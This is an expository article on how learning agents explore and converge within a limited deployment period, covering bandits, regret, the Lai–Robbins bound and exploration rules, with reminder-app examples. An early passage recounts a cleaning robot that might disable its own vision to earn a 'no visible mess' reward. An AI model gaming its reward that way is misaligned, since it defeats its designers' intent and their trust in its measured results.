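# Whether learning AI agents reach optimal behaviour within their deployment period

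## How an agent learns from its own choices

A learning agent is a system that chooses actions, observes the results and changes its later choices accordingly. Recommendation systems, adaptive clinical trials and some robots work this way, and reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies them. Unlike a program that classifies X-rays, which is given its examples, a learning agent has to produce its own by acting. Foster and Rakhlin (2023) point out in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* that it therefore learns nothing about the options it does not try. So the agent has to act for some time before it can know which action is best, and in service those early actions have real effects. The deployment period is the time, counted in decisions, during which the agent's actions have these effects. An agent may or may not reach its best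 behaviour before the period ends.

An agent could be a phone app that decides each afternoon whether to remind its user to go for a walk. Its two actions are sending the reminder and not sending it. The state is everything about the situation that affects the outcome, such as the weather or the number of reminders the user has had this week. The reward is a number, here 1 if the phone's step counter records a walk within the hour and 0 if it does not. The policy is the rule the app uses to pick an action in each state, such as "send on dry weekdays". The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a cycle in which the policy picks an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its picture of the situation and, more slowly, the policy.

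The designers built the app to make the reward large, but the reward is only a stand-in for what they want. A user who shakes the phone on the sofa scores the same as one who walks. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes accidents caused by a wrong objective, which would happen even with perfect learning and unlimited data, from accidents caused by an agent acting on too little knowledge. In its example, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for an office free of visible mess might disable its own vision, and while trying out ways to mop, it might put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. More experience helps prevent the mop accident, but it doesn't stop the robot from disabling its vision and may even make that more likely, since an agent needs time to find such a trick. "Optimal" behaviour therefore means the best behaviour as measured by the reward,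 which is not always what the designers want.

### Repeated choices and choices with consequences

Suppose that today's reminder has no effect on tomorrow. Every afternoon the app then faces the same two options, each with a fixed but unknown average reward. This is a bandit problem, named after the slot machine. A gambler in front of several machines with different payout rates can find the best one only by playing. Similarly, if the app sends a reminder and the user walks, the app gets no data on whether the user would have walked anyway. Foster and Rakhlin note that if the results of all options were revealed each round, picking the option with the best record would work well. In a slightly richer version, the contextual bandit, the app can take the weather into account when it chooses, but its choice has no effect on tomorrow's weather.

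Real users get tired of reminders, and some switch them off. A Markov decision process can model this because each action yields a reward and also affects which state the agent faces next, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Learning becomes harder because the best action today depends on its effects on later days, and a reminder on Monday may cause a missed walk on Friday. The app also needs a good action for every state but can gather experience only in the states it reaches.

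Once actions have later effects, the designers have to decide how much later rewards count. The usual device is a discount factor, a number γ between 0 and 1 that weights down each further step:

total = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is called the effective horizon and is roughly the number of future steps that count. It is 20 steps when γ = 0.95 and 100 when γ = 0.99. Steps beyond the horizon still count, and with γ = 0.95 they carry a little over a third of the total weight. *Reinforcement Learning* also interprets discounting as an assumption that the interaction has a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. Because the horizon is measured in steps, γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of two seconds for a controller that acts ten times a second and 20 days for the reminder app.

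The choice of γ can reverse the best policy. Suppose one reminder raises the chance of a walk by 0.2 today but annoys the user enough to lower it by 0.02 on every later day. With γ = 0.8, the discounted later loss is 0.02 × 4 = 0.08, which is less than today's gain, so sending the reminder is best. With γ = 0.95, the loss rises to 0.02 × 19 = 0.38, so not sending it is better. The effective horizon is also distinct from the deployment period, since an app with a horizon of 20 days may run for a year.

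### Regret

To measure what learning costs, researchers use regret, the total reward lost compared with having taken the best action from the start. For a bandit problem, with m(a) for the average reward of action a and aₜ for the action taken at step t, the formula is

Regret(T) = [m(best) − m(a₁)] + [m(best) − m(a₂)] + … + [m(best) − m(a_T)]

The difference between the best option's average and another option's is that option's gap, so regret is also each gap times the number of times the agent took that option. Suppose the user walks on 60% of days with a reminder and on 40% without, a gap of 0.2. Ten days of an app that is still trying both might look like this:

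| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder sent | yes | no | no | yes | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Reward (walk taken) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Regret so far | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The app withheld the reminder four times, each time lowering the expected number of walks by 0.2, so its regret is 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 walks. The user happened to take six walks, the average number that ten reminders would have produced, but regret excludes this luck because it is calculated from averages. The app does not know those averages, so it cannot calculate its own regret. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) explains that when an agent sees a context such as the weather before choosing, the comparison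 is usually with the best policy instead of the best single option.

Theorists generally want regret per decision to shrink towards zero as the number of decisions grows without limit. That is reasonable, but the app's designers can't tell from this requirement alone how low regret per decision will be by day 90.

### Settling on the wrong action

Exploration means taking an action partly to learn about it, even though another looks better now. An agent that never explores is greedy, meaning that it always takes the action with the best average so far. Suppose a greedy version of the app tries each action once and then always chooses the one with the higher average. The user ignores the first reminder and the next day goes for a walk without one, so reminders have an average of 0 and silence has an average of 1. The average for silence can fall but never reach 0, because it includes a success.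 The app therefore stays silent every day from the second day onwards, although reminders work better, and the average for reminders stays at 0. With the true averages given above, this start has a probability of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

Foster and Rakhlin describe a similar case, in which one action always gives a reward of 1/2 and the other gives 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. After trying each once, a greedy learner has a 1/4 chance of sticking with the worse action. The problem extends beyond contrived examples. In *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, Zhou, Li and Wang (2026) prove that a greedy learner with yes-or-no rewards will, with probability one, eventually settle on a single option for good, and that option may not be the best.

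A more elaborate learner that uses results from one option to predict others can get stuck in the same way. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (2025) shows how, with a proof that relies on a "decoy" option. A few early samples happen to fit a false model of the other options, under which the decoy looks best. The agent then chooses the decoy every time. The results stay close to the decoy's true average, which is also what the false model predicts, so the agent never sees evidence of its mistake.

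Convergence means that a policy has settled. In *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023) start from the standard definition, that an agent has converged when its behaviour or its performance in each state of the environment stops changing. They then propose separate definitions of the two for agents with finite memory. Behaviour has converged when the smallest number of internal states that could produce the agent's future behaviour can no longer fall. Performance has converged when it changes only if the agent's internal state changes. An agent can meet both definitions while doing badly, because neither requires the best policy. An agent can also do well without settling. An app that has correctly found reminders to be better, but still withholds one in twenty as a check, has not settled, yet it loses only 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 of a walk a day.

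Averages over many runs can hide learners that have settled on a worse option. Zhou and colleagues simulated greedy learners whose record for each option starts with some imaginary successes and trials, so that one bad result does less damage. Averaged across 10,000 runs, regret seemed to level off over 5,000 decisions, as it would if learning were over. Their theorem shows that it was still rising linearly, with a very small slope, because a small share of learners had settled on a worse option and would go on losing reward indefinitely.

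### Which deployed systems learn

Many deployed AI systems do not learn from their choices. Their developers train them, freeze the weights (the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts) and release them. Telling a chatbot that it did a good job does not change its weights, as Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, observe that in practice such an agent is as capable on its last day as on its first. If training left a frozen system with a poor policy, a longer deployment period will not improve that policy.

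Other systems keep their weights fixed but adapt to what is in their input, which researchers call in-context learning. The input may hold a record of earlier attempts, or notes that the system retrieves from an outside memory. Tablan and colleagues tested this on 97 simulated customer-service tasks at a bank, with four trials of each. After each trial the agent wrote down a lesson, which it could look up later. When the agent was told only whether it was right or wrong, its share of successful trials rose to 1.6 times that of an agent without the memory. When it also received the correct solution after each failure, the share rose to 2.6 times. Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system, and the feedback in their test was always accurate, whereas customers' feedback is not. Even if the gain is smaller in practice, the test shows that a model can improve in service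 with no change to its weights. But if someone clears the memory, the agent has to start learning again from nothing.

In a third group of systems, developers update the weights during deployment. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, does this with its coding model Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company serves a version of the model to users, turns their responses into rewards, trains on those and ships the improved version. This is online reinforcement learning, and the training method needs samples from the policy it is improving. Cursor ran into this constraint with an earlier model, Tab, which suggests code as a programmer types. After each update the existing samples come from the old policy, so the company has to put the new model in front of users to get fresh ones. Learning time then depends on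 how quickly the company releases new versions as well as on how many decisions users supply.

In a robot with many components, it can be hard to tell whether learning has changed the parameters. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) counts any change to a neural component during deployment as a parameter change, even if everything else stays frozen, whereas a robot that corrects and saves a written program has learned without one. Restoring the old weights and running the robot again can show how much the weight changes contributed.

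A system can also learn both by keeping past attempts in its input and by updating its weights. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, ran a fairly small language model through 109 tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a database, and scored each task before the model could learn from it. The frozen model succeeded on 28.8% of tasks on average. With past attempts in its input it reached 49.4%, and adding weight updates raised this to 51.6%. The task sequences were short, at 21 to 44 tasks each, which may favour learning from the input because a saved attempt is available for the very next task. The same ranking may not hold over thousands of tasks.

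### Decisions needed and decisions available

Whether a system that learns in service finds the best action depends on how many decisions it needs and how many the deployment period provides. A 90-day walking programme with one reminder decision a day provides 90. In *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning*, Russo and Van Roy (2018) consider a simple case with K options whose rewards are constant and spread evenly between 0 and 1. After t tries, the chance that any method has sampled the best option is at most t/K. If the programme had 1,000 reminder wordings to choose from, that chance would be at most 9% by day 90. But a wording within 0.05 of the maximum reward should turn up after about 20 tries, however many wordings there are. Random variation in the rewards would increase the number of tries needed in both cases. An agent with little chance of finding the best action in time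 may still find a nearly best one quite early, and Russo and Van Roy argue for designing agents to aim for that.

A short deployment period also changes what counts as a good learner. Zhou and colleagues split the regret of a greedy learner into the cost of learning, which does not grow with the length of the period, and the cost of settling wrongly, which does:

regret ≈ cost of learning + T × (chance of settling on a worse option × its gap)

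In the reminder example, a user with the unlucky start, which has probability 0.16, loses 0.2 of a walk a day from the second day on. Averaged over all users, that is about 2.8 walks each over 90 days and 29 over 900. Counting only this start, extra trials that prevented it but lost five walks would be a waste in the shorter programme and well worth it in the longer one. Zhou and colleagues derive a similar threshold, a period length that depends on the gaps and the number of options. For shorter periods, the amount of precaution in their formula is zero, and the plain greedy rule is the best choice within the family of methods they study. This all assumes that a wrong choice loses only a little reward and leaves the next choice open, which is true of sending a reminder but not of putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

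## Counting the decisions available and the trials needed

### From calendar time to usable decisions

To judge whether an agent has time to learn, its designers have to count the decisions it will make during deployment. Over 70 days, a reminder app that chooses twice a day makes 140 decisions, a heating controller that acts once an hour makes 1,680, and an advertising system that acts a thousand times a minute makes about 100 million.

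Fewer than that are useful for learning, because a result helps only if it arrives while there are still choices to make. Suppose the app's reward depends on whether the user is still walking two weeks later. The app then makes its first 28 decisions before any result comes in, and the results of its last 28 arrive after the programme has ended. Only 112 results can influence a choice:

usable results = decisions per day × (days in the period − days of delay)

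The same two-week delay would leave the advertising system acting without feedback for 20 million decisions.

Many systems also update in batches, collecting results for a while before changing the policy. With weekly updates, the app can change its policy nine times during the ten weeks. For a fast system, the update schedule can matter more than the supply of data. If the advertising system updates once a day, it makes 1.44 million decisions under each policy. Suppose it spends the first day splitting them evenly between two advertisements, and one has a click rate five percentage points lower than the other. The system loses about 36,000 clicks that day, although a few minutes of data would have been enough to identify the better advertisement.

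The best option may also change before the deployment ends. A user who responds to morning reminders in summer may ignore them in winter. Averaging results from before and after the change pulls the estimates towards the old values. Even if the designers can detect each change, the agent has only until the next one to find the new best option and use it. An hourly controller makes 8,760 decisions a year, but if its best setting changes every 90 days, it has only 2,160 decisions to find and use each new setting.

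All these counts treat each result as independent evidence, but a thousand decisions a minute about the same few users provide much less information than a thousand about different people.

### Three standards of success

Whether the available decisions are enough depends on what the designers mean by success. Much of the theory uses convergence in the limit, which requires regret per decision to shrink towards zero. Lai and Robbins (1985), in *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, call a rule that meets this standard "consistent". They describe a simple one that Robbins had proposed earlier. It reserves certain decisions in advance for each of two options, at increasingly wide intervals, and otherwise picks the option with the better record. It could reserve decisions 1, 4, 16, 64 and so on for one option and 2, 8, 32, 128 and so on for the other. The reminder app would then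 make only eight reserved trials in its 140 decisions.

Consistency guarantees nothing about those 140 decisions. A rule can choose the worst available option in each of its first million decisions and still be consistent, because a million decisions don't affect an average over an unlimited number.

A second standard is to find the best option, or one close to it, with a stated probability after a stated number of trials. Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2025) distinguish two versions in *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*. With fixed confidence, the agent keeps testing until its chance of error is below a chosen level, and a good method needs few trials on average. With a fixed budget, the agent has exactly N trials and tries to maximise the chance that its final answer is right. An app with an end date has a fixed budget, so a fixed-confidence method may still be testing when the programme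 ends.

An agent can save a lot of time by accepting a nearly best option. If it settles for an option within D of the best, it loses at most D on each later decision, or D/(1 − γ) in total when it discounts by γ. In Russo and Van Roy's example with constant rewards, when there are very many options and γ = 0.99, a standard method that keeps looking for the best option has an expected discounted regret of 50. A version that stops at the first good enough option reduces this to at most 10.

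The third standard, low regret over the period, does include the reward lost during the trials. But low regret doesn't show that the agent has found the best option. If two reminders differ by 0.05 in their chance of producing a walk, an app that always sends the worse one loses only 7 expected walks in 140 decisions, so it would meet a target of "regret below 10" without having learned anything. The second and third standards also favour different behaviour during learning. Splitting trials evenly between two options is a good way to identify the better one, but keeping regret low requires moving away from the worse one as soon as there is enough evidence.

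### Why trials grow as one over the gap squared

Suppose two options succeed with probabilities p and q, and an agent tries each n times. The observed success rates vary by chance around the true ones, with variances p(1 − p)/n and q(1 − q)/n. If the trials are independent, the variance of the difference between the observed rates is the sum of these, v/n, where v = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). The standard error of the difference, which is the typical size of its error, is therefore √(v/n).

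This error shrinks only with the square root of n, so four times as many trials halve it. To stand out from the noise, the gap has to be some multiple z of the standard error:

gap = z × √(v/n), and therefore n = z² × v / gap²

Halving the gap quadruples the trials needed. The value of z depends on the error rates the designers will tolerate. A common choice is a 5% chance of reporting a difference when none exists (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the given size (the power). To meet the first condition, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For the observed difference to exceed that threshold 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors above it. Adding the two gives z ≈ 2.80 and z² ≈ 7.85.

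For success rates of 50% and 55%, v is 0.25 + 0.2475 = 0.4975, and n = 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 trials of each option. For 50% and 80%, v is 0.41, the squared gap is 0.09, and about 36 trials of each are enough. The gap is six times as large, which alone divides the number of trials by 36, and the smaller v reduces it a little further. Testing both options takes twice these numbers, and the calendar time depends on the rate of decisions:

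| Rate of decisions | 50% against 55% (3,120 decisions) | 50% against 80% (72 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Two a day | 4.3 years | 36 days |
| One an hour | 130 days | 3 days |
| A thousand a minute | 3.1 minutes | 4.3 seconds |

Any delay before results arrive adds to the testing time. With immediate results, the 70-day app can distinguish 50% from 80% about halfway through its programme, but it cannot distinguish 50% from 55% before the programme ends. Even if it spends the whole programme testing, with 70 trials of each option, the smallest improvement on 50% that it can detect at these error levels is about 22 percentage points. The hourly controller would need 130 days to detect the five-point difference, but its best setting changes every 90 days.

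These thresholds suit a researcher who has to show that a difference exists. An agent only has to choose, and if the two options are equally good, either choice is fine. After 1,560 trials of each, the 50% option has the better record only about 0.3% of the time. If the designers accept a 5% chance of picking the worse option, about 540 trials of each are enough, which would still take the app 540 days. With its 70 trials of each, the app would pick the worse option about 28% of the time, compared with 50% if it chose at random.

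Small gaps take the longest to detect, but missing them loses the fewest successes. Over 140 decisions, always choosing the worse option loses 7 successes when the gap is 0.05 and 42 when it is 0.3. An agent that adapts will lose far fewer than 42, because it can detect the large gap early. In a period of fixed length, an agent therefore tends to lose the most when the gap is intermediate, large enough to matter but too small to detect until much of the period has passed.

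### The Lai and Robbins bound

An agent does not have to divide its trials evenly until the end of a test. It can favour the option that is ahead and go back to the other one only occasionally. Lai and Robbins worked out how few trials of the worse option such an agent can manage with in the long run. Their result covers rules that do well whatever the true success rates are, in the sense that regret eventually grows more slowly than any power of the number of decisions T, even a very small power such as T^0.01. For any rule of this kind,

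average trials of the worse option ≥ (ln T) / I, as T grows without limit

Here ln is the natural logarithm. I is the Kullback–Leibler number, which measures how much evidence an average trial of the worse option gives against the possibility that it is as good as the best one. For yes-or-no rewards with success rates p for the worse option and q for the best,

I = p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

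The logarithm arises because a mistake loses more reward in a longer period. An agent that wrongly dismisses an option for good loses reward on nearly all of the T decisions, so to keep regret low it must limit the chance of this mistake to roughly 1/T. Each trial of the worse option multiplies the evidence against it by about e^I. After n trials the evidence is about e^(nI), which reaches T when n = (ln T)/I.

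For success rates of 50% and 55%, I is 0.005025 and the bound is about 199 ln T. At T = 100,000, that is about 2,300 trials of the worse option and a regret of about 115 successes. For 50% and 80%, the bound is 4.5 ln T, or 52 trials. The gap-squared rule applies here too. Lai and Robbins show that I equals gap²/(2σ²) when rewards follow a normal distribution with variance σ², and for success rates near 50% it is close to 2 × gap². They also construct decision rules that approach the bound in the long run.

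For the app's 140 decisions, the formula gives 199 × 4.94, or about 983 trials of the worse option, which is impossible. The formula gives more trials than decisions for every period from 2 to about 1,450 decisions.

The theorem itself is correct, but it describes a limit. Its condition that regret should grow more slowly than any power of T restricts what a rule does eventually, and leaves it free to do anything in its first 140 decisions. Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz (2016), in *Explore First, Exploit Next*, derive the same bound from an inequality that holds for every T. It compares two possible worlds that differ only in how good option A is:

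n × I ≥ (1 − n/T) × ln(T/m) − ln 2

In this inequality, n is the average number of trials of A in the world where A is worse, and m is the average number of times the same rule chooses another option in the world where A is best. The quantity I now compares A's success rates in the two worlds. For a rule that meets Lai and Robbins's condition, m becomes so small relative to T as T grows that ln(T/m) is nearly ln T, and the other terms become negligible, leaving the familiar bound. When T is 140, ln T is only 4.94, and neither m nor the other terms are negligible.

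The inequality is still useful for short periods. Suppose option B succeeds 55% of the time and A succeeds either 50% or 60% of the time. If A succeeds 60% of the time, the designers want the app to choose B no more than 10 times in 140 decisions. Here I is 0.0204, and solving for n gives about 50. So any rule that meets that limit when A is better must choose A at least about 50 times in 140 when A is worse.

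Garivier and colleagues describe three phases of learning. At first the agent cannot tell the options apart and tries them about equally often, so regret grows almost linearly. A transition follows as differences start to show. Regret grows logarithmically only in the last phase, and they warn that agents may often not reach it in applications, especially with many options. They also prove a minimum length for the first phase, which holds for any method that always picks the best option at least as often as random choice would. For the first 1/(8I) decisions, each worse option gets on average at least half of an equal share. With rates of 50% and 55%, that covers about 25 decisions, and on average at least a quarter of them go to the worse option. Their simulations suggest that the first phase lasts longer than this minimum.

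Even for long periods, the logarithmic formula is only a rough guide. Garivier and colleagues simulated Thompson sampling, a widely used method that picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, on six options with success rates from 0.5% to 5%. Its regret stayed below the supposed lower bound unless T was extremely large. An agent can also beat the figure of 2,300 trials at T = 100,000. It could try the 50% and 55% options 1,560 times each and then use whichever did better for the rest of the period. Counting the 0.3% of cases in which it picks wrongly, it would try the worse option about 1,810 times on average. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rule fails Lai and Robbins's condition. Its 0.3% chance of a permanent mistake never shrinks, so these mistakes would dominate its regret over a long enough period.

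### When an optimal learner stops learning

The bound gives a success in the distant future the same weight as one today, but economists usually discount future rewards, which changes what an ideal learner does. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a seller who does not know how demand depends on price and learns only from sales at the prices it tries. According to the summary in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010), a seller who chooses from a finite set of prices and follows the optimal policy for discounted profit is not, in general, certain to end up with complete information about demand.

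A version of the reminder app shows why. Suppose reminder B produces a walk 55% of the time, and the app has this rate on record. Reminder A is new, and the app initially gives equal probability to A working 60% or 50% of the time. The discount factor is 0.95. Let x be the app's current probability that A is the 60% option. Sending A once more instead of B changes the immediate expected reward by 0.1x − 0.05, which is a loss when x is below 0.5. Even if that one trial revealed A's true success rate, the app would gain only 0.05 on each later decision, and only if A were better. With discounting, this gain is worth at most x × 0.05 × 19 = 0.95x.

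Once x falls below 1/21 (about 4.8%), the loss is larger than the greatest possible gain, so the optimal choice is B. Sending B gives no information about A, so x doesn't change and the app keeps sending B forever.

This can happen when A is the better reminder. The odds against A start at 1. Each failure multiplies them by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 and each success by 0.5/0.6 = 0.83. If A works 60% of the time, these changes average out and the expected odds stay at 1. The app gives up on A by the time the odds pass 20, and the failure that takes them past 20 can raise them to at most 25. For the average to stay at 1, the app must give up with a probability of at least 1/25, or 4%. With a discount factor of 0.99, the same calculation gives at least 0.8%. A more patient agent makes the mistake less often, but the chance in this example is never zero as long as the agent discounts at all.

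Harrison and colleagues show another way learning can stop. In one of their examples, a seller faces one of two demand curves. At price p, the chance of a sale is either 1.4 − 0.9p or 0.8 − 0.3p. Both curves give a chance of one half at a price of 1, so the seller cannot learn from sales at that price which curve is true. A seller who gives the second curve a probability of 2/3 and maximises expected revenue from the next customer will charge exactly 1. That seller will never learn more, and will earn 8% less than possible if the first curve is true and 6% less if the second is. This seller ignores the value of learning. But Harrison and colleagues also report a 1984 result by the economist Andrew McLennan that, for some pairs of demand curves, even a seller who maximises expected discounted revenue over all customers can end up charging such a price.

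An agent may therefore be optimal by one standard and do very badly by another. Francetich and Kreps (2019), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, point out that the optimal strategy under discounting has infinite expected regret when regret is undiscounted and the number of decisions is unlimited. In the reminder example, the agent has at least a 4% chance of losing 0.05 on every later decision, so its expected loss grows without limit. They therefore warn against judging a discounting agent by the regret standard, which ranks methods first by whether they are sure to find the truth eventually and only then by how much they lose while finding it. They also prove that, for the kind of problem they study, the value of the optimal strategy approaches that of knowing the truth from the start as the discount factor approaches 1.

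Whether failure to converge on the best option is a fault therefore depends on whether the discount factor matches what the designers care about. At two decisions a day, a discount factor of 0.95 gives an effective horizon of ten days. If most users delete the app after ten days, giving up on A early may be the right decision. If the programme runs for 70 days and every walk counts equally, the learning method is working correctly but the discount factor is wrong. A greedy agent that gets stuck after one unlucky result is a different case, because its choices don't take into account the value of another trial. Both agents choose the worse option every day, so to tell them apart, the designers need to know how the agent makes its choices and what probability it assigned to the other option being better when it stopped trying it.

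The number of copies also matters. Suppose 100,000 users each have a copy of the app, which uses a discount factor of 0.95, and A is the better reminder for all of them. On average, at least 4,000 copies will settle on B. Each copy has acted optimally on its own evidence. But the developer can see the results from all 100,000, which is more than enough data to know that those copies are wrong.

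## Choosing how the agent explores

An agent's exploration rule determines how many trials it makes and when, while the number it needs depends on the gaps between its options. There are four main rules for repeated one-step choices. Suppose the reminder app has three wordings, A, B and C, which lead to a walk 60%, 40% and 20% of the time. The app doesn't know these rates at the start. The gap from A is 0.2 for B and 0.4 for C, so choosing at random would lead to an average of 0.2 fewer walks per decision than always choosing A.

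### Four rules and what they need to know

The simplest rule is explore then commit. The agent tries each of its K options N times and then uses the one with the best average for the rest of the T decisions:

expected regret = N × (sum of the gaps) + (T − K × N) × (average gap of the option it commits to)

A larger N raises the first term and lowers the second. If the designers know T but not the gaps, they can set N close to (T/K)^(2/3). Slivkins (2019) shows in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* that regret then grows no faster than T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor. If they also know the gap between two options, they can choose an N that makes regret grow only with ln T, according to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Designers who don't know T can restart the rule in phases, each twice as long as the last, although Slivkins notes that discarding everything after each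 phase is not very practical. Even when the gap is known, rules that keep adjusting throughout can do better than rules that strictly separate exploring from committing, as Garivier, Kaufmann and Lattimore (2016) prove in *On Explore-Then-Commit Strategies* for two options with normally distributed rewards.

Epsilon-greedy spreads the exploration out. With probability ε the agent picks an option at random, and otherwise it picks the one with the best average so far. A fixed ε needs no advance knowledge, but the random choices never stop. With ε = 0.1, they lose the app 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 of a walk per decision, however long it runs. The remedy is to shrink ε as the number of decisions t increases, and there are two well-studied schedules:

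ε = (K × ln t / t)^(1/3)

ε = c × K / (d² × t), or 1 if that is smaller

The first schedule can be set without knowing T or the gaps. Slivkins gives it the same T^(2/3) guarantee as explore then commit, but the guarantee holds at every t instead of only at the end. The second schedule comes from *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002). It achieves logarithmic regret if c is large enough (above 5 is sufficient) and d is no larger than the smallest gap, which designers rarely know.

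Upper confidence bound rules give little-tried options the benefit of the doubt. The best-known version, UCB1, tries every option once and then always picks the one with the highest value of

average so far + √(2 × ln t / n)

where n is the number of times the agent has tried that option. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the agent tries the option and slowly grows while the agent neglects it. UCB1 needs to know only the range of the rewards. For rewards between 0 and 1, Auer and colleagues prove that

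expected regret ≤ 8 × ln T × (sum of 1/gap) + 4.3 × (sum of the gaps)

For the three wordings, UCB1 is guaranteed to lose at most 60 ln T + 2.6. Always sending C, the worst possible policy, loses 0.4T, which is below that limit until T reaches about 1,050. The guarantee is therefore useless for an app that makes 140 decisions, although UCB1 actually loses much less than the limit.

Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for each option's success rate, draws one value from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. For yes-or-no rewards, *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (2012) starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. After s successes and f failures, an option's distribution is Beta(s + 1, f + 1), which has mean (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) and narrows as trials accumulate. The rule needs a starting distribution and a model of the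 rewards, but it doesn't need T or the gaps. *Thompson Sampling* (2012) proves that, for yes-or-no rewards, Thompson sampling's regret matches the Lai–Robbins bound in the long run.

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) compares Thompson sampling with epsilon-greedy in an example with three options. The first two have had a thousand trials each, with average rewards of 0.6 and 0.4. The third has had only a few trials, and its estimated average is also 0.4. Thompson sampling picks the three with probabilities of about 82%, 0% and 18%. Epsilon-greedy divides its random choices equally, so it keeps testing the second option as often as the third, although the second has almost no chance of being the best.

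### Ten decisions by hand

To give each rule the same luck, suppose each wording's results are fixed in advance, in the order the app will see them. A gives 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1; B gives 1, 0, 0, 1, 0; and C gives 0, 0, 1. A, the best wording, starts with a failure, while B, the second-best, starts with a success. Each cell below shows the wording sent and its result. Explore then commit uses N = 3, and epsilon-greedy uses ε = 0.1 after trying each wording once.

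| Decision | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore then commit | A 0 | B 1 | C 0 | A 1 | B 0 | C 0 | A 1 | B 0 | C 1 | A 0 | 1.8 |
| Epsilon-greedy | A 0 | B 1 | C 0 | B 0 | B 0 | B 1 | B 0 | A 1 | A 1 | A 0 | 1.4 |
| UCB1 | A 0 | B 1 | C 0 | B 0 | B 0 | A 1 | C 0 | A 1 | A 0 | A 1 | 1.4 |
| Thompson sampling | A 0 | B 1 | B 0 | C 0 | A 1 | A 1 | B 0 | A 0 | A 1 | A 1 | 1.0 |

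Explore-then-commit makes its first nine decisions without using the results. By then A has two successes in three tries and the others have one success each, so it chooses A for every later decision.

After A's early failure, epsilon-greedy keeps choosing B, just as the greedy app kept choosing silence, until a random choice happens to pick A. In this run that happens at decision 8, which is lucky, because a random choice picks A only once in 30 decisions on average. The chance of it happening at least once between decisions 4 and 8 is about 16%.

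UCB1 doesn't depend on this luck. After five decisions, B has one success in three tries and an index of 0.33 + 1.04 = 1.37. A and C each failed in their only try, so each has an index of 0 + 1.79 = 1.79. The app breaks the tie by choosing A, which succeeds. A's index is then 1.84 and C's is 1.89, so the app tries C a second time before returning to A.

The table shows one possible sequence of draws for Thompson sampling. After A's failure and B's success, the chances of sending A, B and C next are exactly 10%, 60% and 30%. At decision 3 the app might draw 0.15 for A, 0.74 for B and 0.48 for C, and so send B. After six decisions the chances are 55%, 32% and 13%. A single failure makes the app less likely to send A but doesn't rule it out, and each later success makes A more likely again.

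### The best rule depends on the length of the period

One run of ten decisions can't rank the rules, because different results or draws would change the order. Expected regret can, and it gives different rankings for different periods:

| Rule | 30 decisions | 1,000 decisions | 100,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit after 3 tries of each | 3.8 | 94 | 9,300 |
| Commit after 30 tries of each | not possible | 29 | 1,200 |
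| Commit after 120 tries of each | not possible | 72 | 90 |
| Fixed ε = 0.1 (random choices alone) | 0.6 | 20 | 2,000 |
| Shrinking ε, with c = 5 and d = 0.2 | 6 | 149 | 494 |
| UCB1 | 4 | 45 | 153 |
| Thompson sampling | no estimate | 25 | 42 |

The figures for the commit rules were calculated from the probability of each possible set of results. The UCB1 figures are approximations that assume each wording's average stays at its true rate. The Thompson sampling figures use the Lai–Robbins formula, here 3.66 ln T, which is rough at 1,000 decisions and useless at 30. The fixed-ε row leaves out mistakes made in the non-random choices, so the true totals are higher.

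Three tries of each wording are enough for a period of 30 decisions but far too few for one of 100,000, because the app commits to a worse wording 37% of the time. With 30 tries this falls to about 6%, and with 120 to about 0.1%. Because the fall is exponential, a period 100 times as long needs only about four times as many tries. For rewards with noise of variance 1 or less, *Selective Reviews of Bandit Problems in AI via a Statistical View* (2024) gives an upper bound of e^(−N × gap² / 4) on the chance that a given worse option is ahead after N tries.

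UCB1 is never the best rule in the table, but its regret is always within about 1.7 times that of the best commit rule, and it can be used without knowing the length of the period. Shrinking ε does badly here because the constants that guarantee logarithmic regret make all of the first 375 choices random. In practice, a much smaller c can work well. Auer and colleagues simulated 100,000 decisions on seven sets of success rates, and a well-tuned shrinking ε was almost always the best of the rules they tried. But no single c worked reasonably well on all seven sets, and a bad choice of c made performance much worse. They could search for a good value by repeating the simulation, but a deployed agent goes through its period only once.

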